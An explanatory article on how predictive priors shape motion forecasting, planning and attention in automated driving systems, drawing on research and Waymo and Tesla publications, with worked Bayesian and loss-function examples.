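# Predictive priors in autonomous driving systems and how they fail in novel situations

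## What is a predictive prior in a driving system?

An automated driving system is the set of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car in place of a person. Some, such as the one in Waymo's robotaxis, drive with nobody behind the wheel. Others, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), do most of the driving while a person watches the road and stands ready to take over. Both kinds have to set the car's speed from moment to moment using incomplete information. For example, a pedestrian at the kerb may step out, or a parked van may hide a cyclist.

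A predictive prior is what a driving system expects of a scene or a road user before it has specific evidence, or in place of such evidence. The word "prior" comes from probability theory, where it means the probability someone gives to an event before seeing the data. A car can get its priors from recorded driving, rules engineers wrote, or a stored map.

### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain of modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data. A localisation module compares these data with a map to find the position of the ego vehicle, the car the system is driving. Perception software finds the objects around the car and sorts them into classes such as vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian. Tracking links the detections from one moment to the next to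 estimate each object's heading and speed. Motion forecasting then predicts the paths of the other road users over the next several seconds, usually as a few candidate paths with a probability for each. The planner uses those forecasts to choose the ego vehicle's path, and the control module turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Priors can enter at any point in this chain, but forecasting depends on them most because no sensor measures intentions. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* that the goals of other road users are never certain.

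An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one trained network that takes in sensor data and outputs a driving plan or control commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network with 29 hidden units that turned a coarse camera image and laser range readings into a steering direction. Today's networks are much larger, and engineers train all their parts jointly, so an error in the final plan leads to changes throughout the network, including the layers that process sensor data. Much of this training is imitation learning, in which a planner learns to reproduce recorded expert driving.

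An end-to-end driving network can still have inner structure. Many such systems produce maps and lists of objects along the way, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They are called end-to-end because training couples these parts around the final driving behaviour. Waymo places its own system between the two designs. According to the company's own account, *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), two encoders, one for fast sensor fusion and one built on a vision-language model, feed a decoder that predicts other road users, produces maps and generates paths for the car. A separate layer then checks each path. Nebot and Berrio Perez, who are outside observers, describe Tesla's version 12, released in 2024, as going further, with one network replacing everything between the cameras and the controls.

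Researchers differ on how far the industry has moved to end-to-end learning. Nebot and Berrio Perez see a decisive shift by 2024–2025, while Ullrich and colleagues, writing at about the same time, still describe the modular chain as the dominant design, with more and more AI inside the modules. The choice of design matters in practice for priors because an engineer can look up an assumption in a module's code but not in a network.

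### How a prior combines with evidence

Bayes' rule gives the exact relation between a prior, a piece of evidence and the resulting probability. For a pedestrian who may step into the road, and a cue that the car's sensors pick up, it reads:

P(steps out | cue) = P(cue | steps out) × P(steps out) / P(cue)

The term P(steps out) is the prior. The rule is easier to use with odds. The odds after seeing the cue equal the prior odds multiplied by how many times likelier the cue is when someone is about to step out than when they are not.

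Suppose, using invented figures, that one pedestrian in 1,000 at an ordinary kerb steps out in front of a car, and that people about to step out are 20 times likelier than others to turn their body towards the road. The prior odds that a pedestrian will step out are 1 to 999. Seeing the pedestrian turn raises the odds to 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or about 2%. The probability stays low because so few pedestrians step out. Of 100,000 pedestrians, 100 step out and 99,900 don't. If 60% of the first group and 3% of the second turn towards the road, the car will see 60 people turn who then step out and 2,997 who don't.

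If the same pedestrian is at a crossing, where one in 50 steps out, the prior odds are 1 to 49. The cue raises them to 20 to 49, which is a probability of 20/69, or about 29%. The sensors detect the same thing in both places. To reach 29% at the ordinary kerb, the cue would have to be about 400 times more likely when a pedestrian is about to step into the road than when they are not, which is evidence nearly as strong as seeing the foot leave the pavement.

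So a prior matters most where the evidence is weak, such as at a distance, in the dark or behind an obstruction. A prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the sensors detect. A prior that suits one street can be badly wrong on another. Outside a stadium after a match, one pedestrian in 50 may step out anywhere along the road. A car that still uses the figure for an ordinary kerb will compute 2% when the right answer is 29%, even if its sensors and arithmetic are working correctly.

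Ullrich and colleagues make a similar point with two photographs in which the free space ahead of the car looks much the same. One shows a motorway with a queue in the right-hand lane, and the car may use the space. The other shows a school at the end of the day with a bus waiting opposite, where children may come out from between parked cars. The risk on the second street is much lower on a school holiday. A useful prior therefore has to depend on a lot of context.

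### Why a car cannot drive without priors

Two cars travelling in opposite directions at 50 km/h on an ordinary road pass within a couple of metres of each other. The oncoming driver could swerve across the centre line in about a second. A planner that treated a swerve as at least as likely as staying in lane would have to stop for every oncoming car and, by the same reasoning, for every person on the pavement.

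Roboticists call the extreme case the freezing robot problem. In the original definition, quoted in *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024), it occurs when the environment is so complex that "the planner decides that all forward paths are unsafe" and the robot stops or makes needless manoeuvres. The paper argues that this definition is too narrow because the trouble starts well before a full stop, as when an autonomous vehicle creeps across an intersection. It cites one study in which performance fell threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which freezing began only at 0.55.

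Better forecasts alone do not solve this. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) identifies one cause as overly cautious predictions for each person, which together cover every way forward. But it also cites an earlier argument that a robot with perfect knowledge of everyone's path would still freeze without a model of cooperation, because it would not expect people to make room for it. These results concern robots among pedestrians, though a car merging into dense traffic faces a similar problem. The strength of a car's prior that others will cooperate also affects how boldly it drives. According to Ullrich and colleagues, forecasts that account for the ego vehicle's plan, and so allow for others reacting to it, lead to more aggressive driving, while forecasts that ignore the plan lead to more passive driving.

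### Where the priors sit

Hand-written assumptions are the easiest to inspect. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) provides an example. Its method computes all the space that another car could physically reach, then removes every part that would involve breaking a traffic rule, such as overtaking past a no-passing sign or leaving the road. In Bayesian terms, the method gives unlawful driving a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it as long as the assumption stays in force.

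A stored map is a prior about the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described one in its report on the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber had mapped its routes by driving them manually while the sensors recorded lane markings, kerbs, signals, signs, gradients and buildings. The car used the mapped route as its initial motion plan, and its software continually matched what the sensors detected against the map. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such maps a "prior" and compares them to memory, used as one more input alongside the sensors. A map can help the car respond to a stop sign that a lorry hides from its cameras, but it can also still show a sign that a road crew has removed, until the map is updated.

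Object classes carry priors about behaviour. Uber's software gave most detected objects a goal typical of their class. A vehicle in a travel lane, for instance, would generally get the goal of following that lane. The software gave objects classed as "other" no goal and treated them as stationary. It also gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but according to the NTSB, it could still use their measured speed to predict a crossing if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. As in the kerb example, the prior for a pedestrian stepping into the road away from a crossing was so low that the software could predict it only from observed movement.

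In a trained network, the priors are stored in the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. No single weight holds the chance that a pedestrian steps out. Training mixes that chance with the network's response to the cue, the street and the light, so an engineer has no table to look it up in. Kapse similarly complains that the user of an end-to-end model cannot trace a bad decision back to its cause. A network that learns what is relevant from data, as Waymo's 2026 post recommends in place of "brittle human priors", still has priors, and they are harder to see.

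People usually discover a system's priors through its mistakes. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for some 30 years, recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A network can also learn a shortcut, a cue that goes with the right action in training but is not the reason for it. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests for a shortcut by placing a traffic cone in the neighbouring lane, where it should make no difference, to see whether a model changes lanes just because a cone is there.

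Such tests come in two main forms. Open-loop testing compares a model's plan with a recording. Waymo likens an open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, where the traffic moves but doesn't react to you. In closed-loop testing, the model drives, usually in a simulator, and its actions affect what happens next. Some experiments also use a privileged planner, which gets the true positions of objects from the simulator instead of estimating them from sensor data, so perception errors can't explain its collisions.

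### Familiar and unfamiliar situations

A situation is in-distribution if it is like those in the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike them. In Koopman's example, the training data form two clusters, one from dry days and one from wet days. A frozen or flooded road lies far outside both. A damp road after the rain has stopped lies between them, and the system might arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet.

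*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) defines a corner case with a formula. If x is what a sensor records, y is its correct label and P is the distribution of the training data, then a new case is a corner case when P(x, y) ≈ 0. The formula doesn't specify how close to zero P(x, y) must be, and because no two camera images are identical, applying it requires some measure of similarity. It is useful because it defines novelty by the training data rather than by what surprises people. The paper mentions an older scheme that lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler had sold systems that drive themselves only in traffic jams. Under the formula, fog also stops being a corner case once the training data contain enough of it.

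The benefit of collecting more data is limited by the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together occur regularly. If 10,000 kinds of situation each occur once in 10 million miles, a car encounters one of them every 1,000 miles on average, and a fleet that drives millions of miles a week has thousands of these encounters. Most of the kinds will still be missing from any one set of recordings. Where they are missing, the model has epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what it has learned and which suitable data could reduce. Some of the uncertainty about whether a particular pedestrian will step out is different, because it would remain however much driving the model had learned from.

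Novelty can arise in four ways, which call for different abilities:

- A new appearance: fog covers a street that the training data show only in clear weather. The street and its users are the same, but every pixel has changed.
- A new object: a wild animal crosses where the training data contain only pedestrians.
- A new behaviour by a road user: an ordinary car on a motorway suddenly cuts across three lanes.
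- A new action required of the ego vehicle: lorries block both lanes completely, and the car has to stop and wait, which the recorded drivers almost never did.

Schmidt and colleagues' formula covers the first two, but they concede that some risky situations call for a change of behaviour that cannot be determined from a single image. On the blocked road, for example, perception software may recognise every lorry, in good light and at a normal distance, and the planner may still have no example of the right response.

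Real situations often combine these kinds, or contain nothing new except the combination. Koopman gives the example of a pedestrian crossing at a stop sign. If the sign is on a fixed post, the car stops, lets the pedestrian cross and drives on. But if the pedestrian is a construction worker holding the sign, the car must wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Any good training set will include people, poles and stop signs, but the right action here depends on whether the pole is fixed in the ground.

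When a driving system cannot continue normally, it needs a fallback, which may be to slow down, stop, pull over or request human help. In driverless services, remote assistance staff respond to these requests, usually without steering the car. Koopman considers these staff essential to safety rather than optional advisers, and adds that the arrangement depends on the car detecting when it needs help.

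## How does a driving model learn what usually happens next?

A motion forecasting model learns from recorded traffic, which shows what every car, cyclist and pedestrian did next. Engineers cut the recordings into short stretches, give the model the first few seconds of each and train it to predict the rest. Over millions of examples, the model learns how people usually move in a given kind of scene, but it learns what they do occasionally much less well.

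### From a traffic scene to several possible paths

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a research model from Waymo that predicts 11 seconds of movement from five seconds of history. Its inputs are:

- Tracks: the position, heading, velocity and size of each road user at each moment.
- Map: short line segments that trace the road, each with a position, a direction and a type.
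- Signals: the position and state of each traffic light over time, and how confident the perception software is of that state.

The model gets no camera images. If the tracks don't include which way a pedestrian is looking, the forecast can't depend on it.

Forecasting models predict several possible paths, each with a probability, because a single average path can be wrong for every driver. If half the drivers at a T-junction turn left and half turn right, the average of their paths runs straight ahead, off the road.

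Many models have a fixed number of slots for these paths, often six. Each slot starts as a list of numbers, called a query. The network updates the query with information about the scene, then turns it into one path. *DeMo++* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) calls this design "one-query-one-trajectory".

A language model writes by predicting one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. A token-based forecaster has a vocabulary of small movements instead, and predicts each road user's next movement from the scene and everyone's movements so far. Baniodeh and colleagues' model predicts one token per road user every half second, for a total of 176 tokens for eight road users. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated runs give different futures. The researchers run it 64 times and group the results into 12 representative paths.

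The choice of vocabulary is a kind of prior. *Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared a vocabulary of 2,048 typical movements, clustered from recorded paths, with one of 169 accelerations. The average error over eight seconds was 3.53 metres with the clustered movements and 3.13 metres with the accelerations. Wang and colleagues point out that clustered vocabularies have limited coverage and depend on the quality of the recordings. A swerve unlike any in the recordings may have no close match in a clustered vocabulary.

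Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps until a plausible path remains. Engineers train them by adding noise to recorded paths and having the network learn to undo it. Zhang and colleagues mention two recent systems, DiffusionDrive and GoalFlow, that plan the ego vehicle's path in this or a similar way. Both systems still learn from recorded paths, so common movements dominate here too.

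### How training scores a forecast

Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. For a token-based model, the loss on one example is:

L = −Σ ln p(recorded token | scene, earlier tokens)

The loss is a sum over all road users and time steps. A recorded movement adds 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and 4.6 nats if the model gave it 1%. Nats are the unit for natural logarithms.

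Models with slots need a loss that covers both the probabilities and the shapes of the paths. A common form is:

L = −ln π_k − Σ ln N(y_t; μ_t, σ_t)

Here k is the candidate that training matches to the recorded path, and π_k is its probability. N is a bell curve centred on the candidate's predicted position μ_t, with spread σ_t, and y_t is the road user's actual position at time t. *UniMotion* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a loss with these two parts to fine-tune its model for prediction. Only the matched candidate's shape has to fit the recording, so the other candidates can represent different manoeuvres.

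Once the model is trained, researchers usually measure its accuracy in metres. If ŷ_t^k is candidate k's position at time t, and T is the last time step, the two standard metrics are:

minADE = min over k of (1/T) Σ ‖ŷ_t^k − y_t‖

minFDE = min over k of ‖ŷ_T^k − y_T‖

The first, minimum average displacement error (minADE), is the average distance between the recorded path and the closest candidate. The second, minimum final displacement error (minFDE), compares only the end points. On Waymo's public motion dataset, with six candidates per road user, UniMotion's minADE was 0.57 metres and its minFDE was 1.16 metres. For about 12% of road users, all six candidates missed by more than the benchmark's tolerance.

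Neither metric uses the candidates' probabilities, so a model gets full credit for a correct path even if it gave that path a very low probability. Researchers also average both metrics over all road users, so a very bad forecast for one driver in a thousand barely changes the score.

### Why rare movements count for so little

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 scenes that look alike to the model, each with a pedestrian waiting at a kerb, and that in 10 of them the pedestrian steps out. If the model gives stepping out a probability q, its average loss is:

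L(q) = −0.001 ln q − 0.999 ln(1 − q)

This loss is lowest when q = 0.001, so a model that minimises it will learn the observed frequency, 0.1%, which is correct for these scenes. But a large error in q raises the loss very little. The average loss is 0.0079 nats at q = 0.001 and 0.0138 at one in a million, a difference of about 0.006 nats for a probability that is a thousand times too low. A model that gives 60% to a turn that half of all drivers make has a loss 0.020 nats above its minimum, more than three times as much. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by making small corrections to the probabilities of common choices.

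The model also trains on the rare examples very seldom. Baniodeh and colleagues had 541 million training examples and used 512 at each step. If only 10 of the 541 million showed a pedestrian stepping out from such a kerb, the model would train on one about every 100,000 steps.

Even a model that has learned the exact 0.1% chance that the pedestrian steps out will usually leave that event out of its forecast. In 64 random runs, the chance that the pedestrian steps out at least once is about 6%. In 1,024 runs, the most that Baniodeh and colleagues tried, it is about 64%. Grouping the runs into a few representative paths may still drop the one or two that show the pedestrian stepping out.

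Limiting the number of paths a model can predict creates a similar problem. Suppose a model can predict six paths for a car that almost always stays in its lane, and that the car's position after eight seconds is equally likely to be anywhere along a 60-metre stretch. Six evenly spaced end points give an average error of 2.5 metres. In one case in 1,000, the car instead turns into a driveway 40 metres from the nearest of these points. Using one of the six paths for the driveway would cut the error by 40 metres in that case, or 0.04 metres on average, but the remaining five would have an average error of 3 metres in the lane. Six paths that stay in the lane therefore give a lower minFDE unless drivers take the driveway more than about once in 80 cases.

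An experiment by Song and colleagues shows that accuracy and variety can conflict. They fine-tuned UniMotion with and without a fixed set of "intention points", which steer the candidates in different directions. Without these points, minADE improved from 0.641 to 0.617 metres. But the model's score fell from 0.386 to 0.339 on a metric that sorts recorded movements into groups such as straight, left turn and U-turn and weights every group equally. That metric is a better check on unusual manoeuvres than minADE, but it has no group for driving the wrong way or reversing out of a blocked street.

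### How a lane map shapes the forecast

Nearly all the vehicles in the training data follow lanes, so the model learns a strong connection between the lines on the map and where vehicles go. This usually improves forecasts. When Wang and colleagues improved how their model represented road users' positions relative to the map, the rate at which its simulated road users left the road fell from 0.198 to 0.175.

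The same connection misleads the model when a driver mounts the verge to let an ambulance past. The first half second of sideways movement looks much like ordinary drifting within a lane, and the training data contains far more drifting than verge-mounting. The model may keep predicting a return to the lane until the vehicle has clearly left it. Some models first choose a likely end point, then draw a path to it. If all the end points lie on lanes, such a model cannot predict that the driver will stop on the verge.

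### From predicting others to driving the car

Planners learn in much the same way. In its basic form, imitation learning looks for the weights θ that minimise:

L(θ) = −Σ ln π_θ(a_t | s_t, route)

Here s_t is the scene at time t, a_t is what the expert driver did, and π_θ is the probability the planner gave that action. The formula does not include why the driver acted or how much harm another action would have caused. Failing to copy a driver who brakes for a child can add the same amount to the loss as failing to copy one who brakes for a plastic bag. Wang and colleagues also note that imitation can lead to shortcuts and to errors that build up as the car drives.

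Baniodeh and colleagues turned their forecasters into planners with a short round of extra training, which used at least 1,000 times less computation than the original training. So the planner learned most of what it uses to drive from predicting traffic. At each step in the simulator, it generates 128 possible plans and picks the one closest on average to all the others, adjusted for how far each plan gets along the route. If 120 plans carry on and eight brake, the car will almost certainly carry on. Discarding stray plans this way is sensible on an ordinary street, but braking may be the right choice when something unusual is happening.

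UniMotion uses one network to simulate traffic, predict it and plan. To plan, it first predicts the paths of other road users, then generates the ego vehicle's path step by step from those predictions. When Song and colleagues fine-tuned it for planning, they replaced incorrect predictions with the true paths. This makes training cleaner but gives the planner little practice at driving with a wrong forecast, which it will sometimes have to do on the road.

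UniMotion had fewer collisions than an earlier planner, DIPP, but did slightly worse at red lights, with a violation score of 1.309 against 1.235. Song and colleagues attribute this to training only on recorded paths, without explicit traffic rules. They also report that the model has difficulty predicting others' sudden turns and planning sudden U-turns.

### What companies have published about their cars

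Waymo and Tesla have described their deployed systems in much less detail than researchers give for their models. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that Waymo's encoders learn from the decoder's errors during training what information about each object to keep and what to leave out. A detail that rarely affected the right action in training could therefore be lost before it reaches the decoder. The article suggests that Waymo's object representations resemble those in an earlier Waymo research paper, but the company has not confirmed this.

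Waymo no longer relies on imitation alone. According to Waymo's 2025 account, it once depended heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. A separate model flags poor driving in the driverless recordings, and the company generates better alternatives for training. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the system drives in simulation and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In principle this can help with rare events, because engineers can make the penalty for a collision as large as they like, even if collisions seldom occur.

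Waymo's cars also get knowledge from a vision-language model that draws on Google's Gemini. If a vehicle is on fire but the lanes beside it are clear, for example, Waymo says this model can prompt the car to turn around or take another route. The model can help even if the driving data contain very few fires, because Gemini has learned about fires elsewhere. But Waymo acknowledges in its 2026 post that such models are too slow for real-time control. Waymo also has to compress its large models into smaller ones that can run in a car. It says the smaller models keep the performance of the large ones, but gives no separate figures for rare situations.

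In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) says that Tesla's single network takes in camera video, maps, navigation and the car's own motion, and outputs the next steering and acceleration commands. In his illustration, the network has to reduce about two billion input tokens to two output tokens without learning false patterns, such as braking because tree branches are shaking. To avoid such errors, Tesla searches its customers' cars for rare cases and trains the network on them. Elluswamy showed a clip in which a Tesla slows down as the car ahead begins to spin, before that car hits a barrier and comes back across the road. The clip suggests that the system can anticipate more than the other car's current direction of travel, but a single clip chosen by Tesla can't show how often the system reacts this well.

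In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving. The release notes, which Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces, describe a vision encoder trained on millions of internet videos and credit it with a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". This is Tesla's own figure, and the rate can also depend on how readily drivers take over. Elon Musk had said the model would have about 10 times as many parameters (adjustable weights) as the last one, but techAU's *Tesla FSD V15 is rolling out with new Reality View* notes that Tesla has not published the numbers. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD v15's 'Reality View' has one complaint* (2026) puts the driving model at roughly three billion parameters. A separate diffusion model with about one billion parameters only draws the picture on the driver's screen.

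### What more data can and cannot do

Baniodeh and colleagues measured how forecasting improves with scale. They trained 84 models of between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, using a dataset of 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's safety drivers. The loss followed the curve:

L(C) = aC^b + L∞

C is the amount of computation used in training, b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that more computation does not lower. The best use of 10 times as much computation was to train a model about 4.3 times as large on about 2.8 times as many examples. Failures in closed-loop simulation also fell as computation grew. The researchers don't know whether the floor reflects real unpredictability in traffic or the limits of their data and inputs.

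For the same amount of computation, the best forecasting model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed far more data. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect this is partly because most driving data show uninteresting behaviour, such as driving straight, so it takes a lot of driving to capture less common behaviour. Wang and colleagues had a much smaller dataset, which limited what they gained from a larger model. Their 11.6-million-parameter model fitted its training data better than their 3.7-million-parameter model did (a loss of 1.37 against 1.47) but did no better on new scenes (1.49 against 1.48).

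A falling average loss is weak evidence of progress on rare events, because they contribute so little to it. More data of the same kind doesn't change how often these events occur. If 10 pedestrians in 10,000 step out, then about 1,000 in a million will, and the model should still predict a 0.1% chance. But the extra data can help the model predict which pedestrians are about to step out. If 60% of those who step out turn towards the road first, then 10 examples contain about six turns, too few for the model to easily distinguish a useful cue from a coincidence, like the colour of a coat. The 1,000 examples in the larger dataset contain about 600 turns, which is enough.

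Some situations will be missing from the data. The 447,000 hours cover 5.6 million miles, so a situation that occurs once in 10 million miles has about a 57% chance of not appearing. Ten times as much driving would almost certainly include it, but would provide only five or six examples. Recording other drivers is one way to get more. Baniodeh and colleagues found that 10 miles of watching other vehicles were as useful for training the planner as two to three miles of recorded expert driving, though all their observations came from Waymo's own cars.

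Companies can also change the mix of training data by searching for rare cases and training on them more often. Baniodeh and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zheng and colleagues in which adding more long-tail scenarios produced significant gains, and Waymo's 2026 conference slides list finding the most valuable data as a challenge. However, training on rare cases more often also changes the frequencies that the model learns. If engineers use 100 copies of each of the 10 examples of a pedestrian stepping out, those examples make up 1,000 of 10,990 scenes, and the loss is now lowest when the model predicts a probability of about 9% instead of 0.1%. Unless the engineers correct for this, the car will brake for many people who would have stayed on the kerb.

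## How do priors let a car look and check less?

A driver who can predict the next few seconds of an ordinary road doesn't have to watch all of it all the time. Researchers measured this reduced need to look in human drivers decades before the first robotaxi, and later experiments showed the drawbacks of looking less when the prediction is wrong.

### How long people can drive without looking

In the 1960s John Senders had people drive with a visor that repeatedly blocked their view. In *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving*, Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues (1967) assumed that a driver's uncertainty about the car's position and about other vehicles or obstacles grows between looks, and that the driver looks again when it passes a threshold.

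In one test, the researchers fixed how long drivers went without sight of the road and let them choose their speed. In the other, they fixed the speed and let drivers choose how long to go without sight. *The effect of an occlusion-induced delay on braking behavior in critical situations* (de Winter, Saffarian and Senders, 2022) reports that the fixed periods without sight ranged from 1 to 9 seconds and the fixed speeds from 22 to 60 mph (35 to 97 km/h). Each look lasted between a quarter of a second and a second. Drivers slowed down when they had to go longer without seeing, and they asked to see the road sooner when they had to drive faster.

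Kujala, Kircher and Ahlström (2021), in *A Review of Occlusion as a Tool to Assess Attentional Demand*, reviewed 57 studies that used occlusion, which intermittently blocks a driver's view. Drivers generally choose to have their view blocked for less of the time at higher speeds, in narrower lanes and in sharper curves. Yet they go longer without looking on motorways, where they drive faster, than in towns or on country roads. Kujala and colleagues conclude that how long a driver can go without looking depends on how predictable the situation is. Experienced drivers, who predict better, can also go longer.

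Most drivers look back at the road before they have to. In one of the reviewed studies, drivers looked again after about 40% of the time it would have taken the car to cross the lane edge. In another, drivers in a simulated motorway curve with other traffic permanently lost their view of the road and crashed after about seven seconds on average.

### Slower responses to the unexpected

*A farewell to brake reaction times* (Markkula et al., 2016) cites a 2000 review by Green that estimated how long drivers take to brake. Green's figures were 0.70 to 0.75 seconds for a fully anticipated event, 1.25 seconds for a common but unexpected one, such as brake lights ahead, and 1.5 seconds for a surprise, such as something suddenly entering the car's path. At 50 km/h, a surprised driver travels about 10 metres farther before braking than one who fully anticipated the event.

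Expectation can also stop a driver from responding at all. In *Do familiarity and expectations change perception?*, Martens and Fox (2007) tracked people's eyes as they repeatedly drove the same simulated route. Their glances at the traffic signs became shorter, although they remembered the signs better. On the last drive, the researchers changed one intersection so that drivers who previously had priority now had to yield. The drivers glanced at the new sign, but only two of the 12 responded, and only after they had crossed the priority road markings. *The Danger of Incorrect Expectations In Driving* describes a series of such studies with 250 experienced drivers in total, some of whom also looked at the changed information without responding.

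Martens (2004), in *Stimuli fixation and manual response as a function of expectancies*, calls this way of processing information very economical, but adequate only while the expectations are correct. The results from the changed intersection show that a driver can look at a sign and still act as if it had not changed, so looking should not be equated with checking.

### Active inference: putting a value on looking

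Senders's threshold explains when a driver looks, but a driver also has to weigh looking against other things, such as arriving on time. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly*, from Waymo, Texas A&M University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, built a model of human driving that makes both decisions with one calculation. It uses active inference, a theory from computational neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that minimise a quantity called expected free energy:

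G(π) = −(pragmatic value + epistemic value)

Pragmatic value = E[ln P(o)]

Epistemic value = E[D_KL(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here π is a policy, or sequence of planned actions, s is the future states of the world, and o is what the driver will observe. Q is the driver's belief about what will happen under the policy, and E is an average over that belief.

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match what the driver wants. P(o) is also a prior, but unlike the predictive priors discussed so far, it gives high probability to the observations the driver prefers. In Engström and colleagues' model, the preferred speed follows a bell curve centred on 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 1 m/s, so a moment at 8 m/s scores 2 nats less than a moment at 10 m/s. The curve for acceleration is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², so braking at 1 m/s² also lowers the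 score by 2 nats. A conflict with a pedestrian has such a low preferred probability that avoiding it outweighs everything else.

Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the size of the change from the belief before an observation to the belief after it. The same value can be written as a difference between two entropies, which are measures of uncertainty:

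Epistemic value = H[Q(o | π)] − E[H[P(o | s)]]

The first term is large when the driver can't predict what a look will reveal, and the second is large when the look would be unreliable, for example because the street is dark. So a look is most useful when its result is uncertain and the view is clear.

Both values are in the same units, so the model can trade one against the other. Moving past a parked bus often provides both, since it brings the driver closer to the destination and gives a better view.

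### How the model chooses an action

The model can't calculate these averages exactly, so it approximates them with particles. Each particle is one complete guess about the current state of the world. If the driver thinks there is a 20% chance of a pedestrian behind a bus, about a fifth of the particles contain a pedestrian. The model then repeats these steps every 0.2 seconds:

1. It samples many possible sequences of actions for the next four seconds.
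2. It simulates each sequence from a set of particles, then calculates the expected free energy.
3. It keeps the best-scoring sequences, samples new ones similar to them and scores those, for several rounds.
4. It carries out only the first action of the resulting plan.
5. It moves the particles forward in time and multiplies each particle's weight by the probability that this particle gave to the new observation.
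6. If a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set, in which likely particles appear more often.

The last two steps approximate Bayes' rule. They can make an unlikely guess dominant within a few observations, but a guess that no particle contains stays at zero probability, as any guess with a zero prior does under Bayes' rule.

### A hidden pedestrian and a phone

In Engström and colleagues' first simulation, the car approaches a large object, such as a parked bus, that may hide a pedestrian. The modelled driver starts at 10 m/s and believes there is a 20% chance that a pedestrian is behind the object, and that any pedestrian there would certainly step out. The driver slows down, sees after about three seconds that no pedestrian is there, and speeds up again.

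When the car could move sideways within its lane, it moved left to see past the object and resolved the uncertainty about a second earlier. Leaving the middle of the lane, which the driver prefers, temporarily lowered the pragmatic value, but the epistemic value of the better view made up for the loss.

The researchers then set the driver's believed chance of a pedestrian to 0%, while still assuming a true chance of 20%. The driver kept to about 10 m/s and no longer moved left, which was the best plan available given its belief. Engström and colleagues compare this to a novice who hasn't yet learned how often people step out.

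In the second simulation, the driver wants to look at something inside the car, such as a phone, while driving on an empty, straight road. Small random disturbances to the steering make the driver less and less sure of the car's position. Like human drivers, the modelled driver drove more slowly, wandered more within the lane and made more large steering corrections than a driver who always watches the road. Narrowing the lane from 3 to 2.5 metres led to lower speeds and to shorter, more frequent glances away from the road. If the driver strongly preferred to keep up its speed, it could look away only briefly.

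These simulations, which use values the researchers set by hand, reproduce the direction of well-known effects in human drivers but are weaker evidence about the size of those effects. For example, a simulated look at the road usually lasts a single 0.2-second step because the model updates its belief instantly.

Values can also come from data. In *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023) trained a related model on recordings of drivers following other cars on a highway in China. The model predicted the drivers' acceleration better than a standard rule-based model, and about as well as neural networks in three of four tests.

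### When the next look comes too late

A simple calculation shows how a wrong prior affects the timing of looks. Suppose an agent's uncertainty about its sideways position grows as a variance of r square metres per second, starting from zero after each look. If it tolerates a standard deviation of d metres, it should look again after:

t = d² / r

With d = 0.4 m and a believed r of 0.04 m² per second, the agent looks every 0.16 / 0.04 = 4 seconds. If a gusty wind raises the true growth to 0.16 m² per second, the variance after four seconds is 0.64 m². That is a standard deviation of 0.8 m, twice what the agent tolerates. It should have looked after one second. At 10 m/s, it drives 40 m between looks instead of 10 m.

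The wrong belief also lowers the value the agent expects from looking. Say a look measures the position with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. For bell-shaped uncertainty with variance σ², the expected information is:

½ ln(1 + σ² / 0.01)

After one second, the agent estimates the variance at 0.04 m² and expects to gain 0.80 nats from a look. With the true variance of 0.16 m², it would expect 1.42 nats, so it undervalues the look when it should take it.

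The effect is stronger for rare events. If a driver believes there is a 20% chance of a hidden pedestrian, a look that would show for certain whether one is there has an epistemic value of 0.50 nats. A driver who believes the chance is 1% expects only 0.056 nats from the same look. But if the true chance is 20%, looking would change this second driver's belief by 0.93 nats on average, about 17 times what the driver expects, because one look in five would reveal a pedestrian, which the driver thought almost impossible. At a believed chance of 0%, the expected value is zero, which is why the modelled driver stopped moving left.

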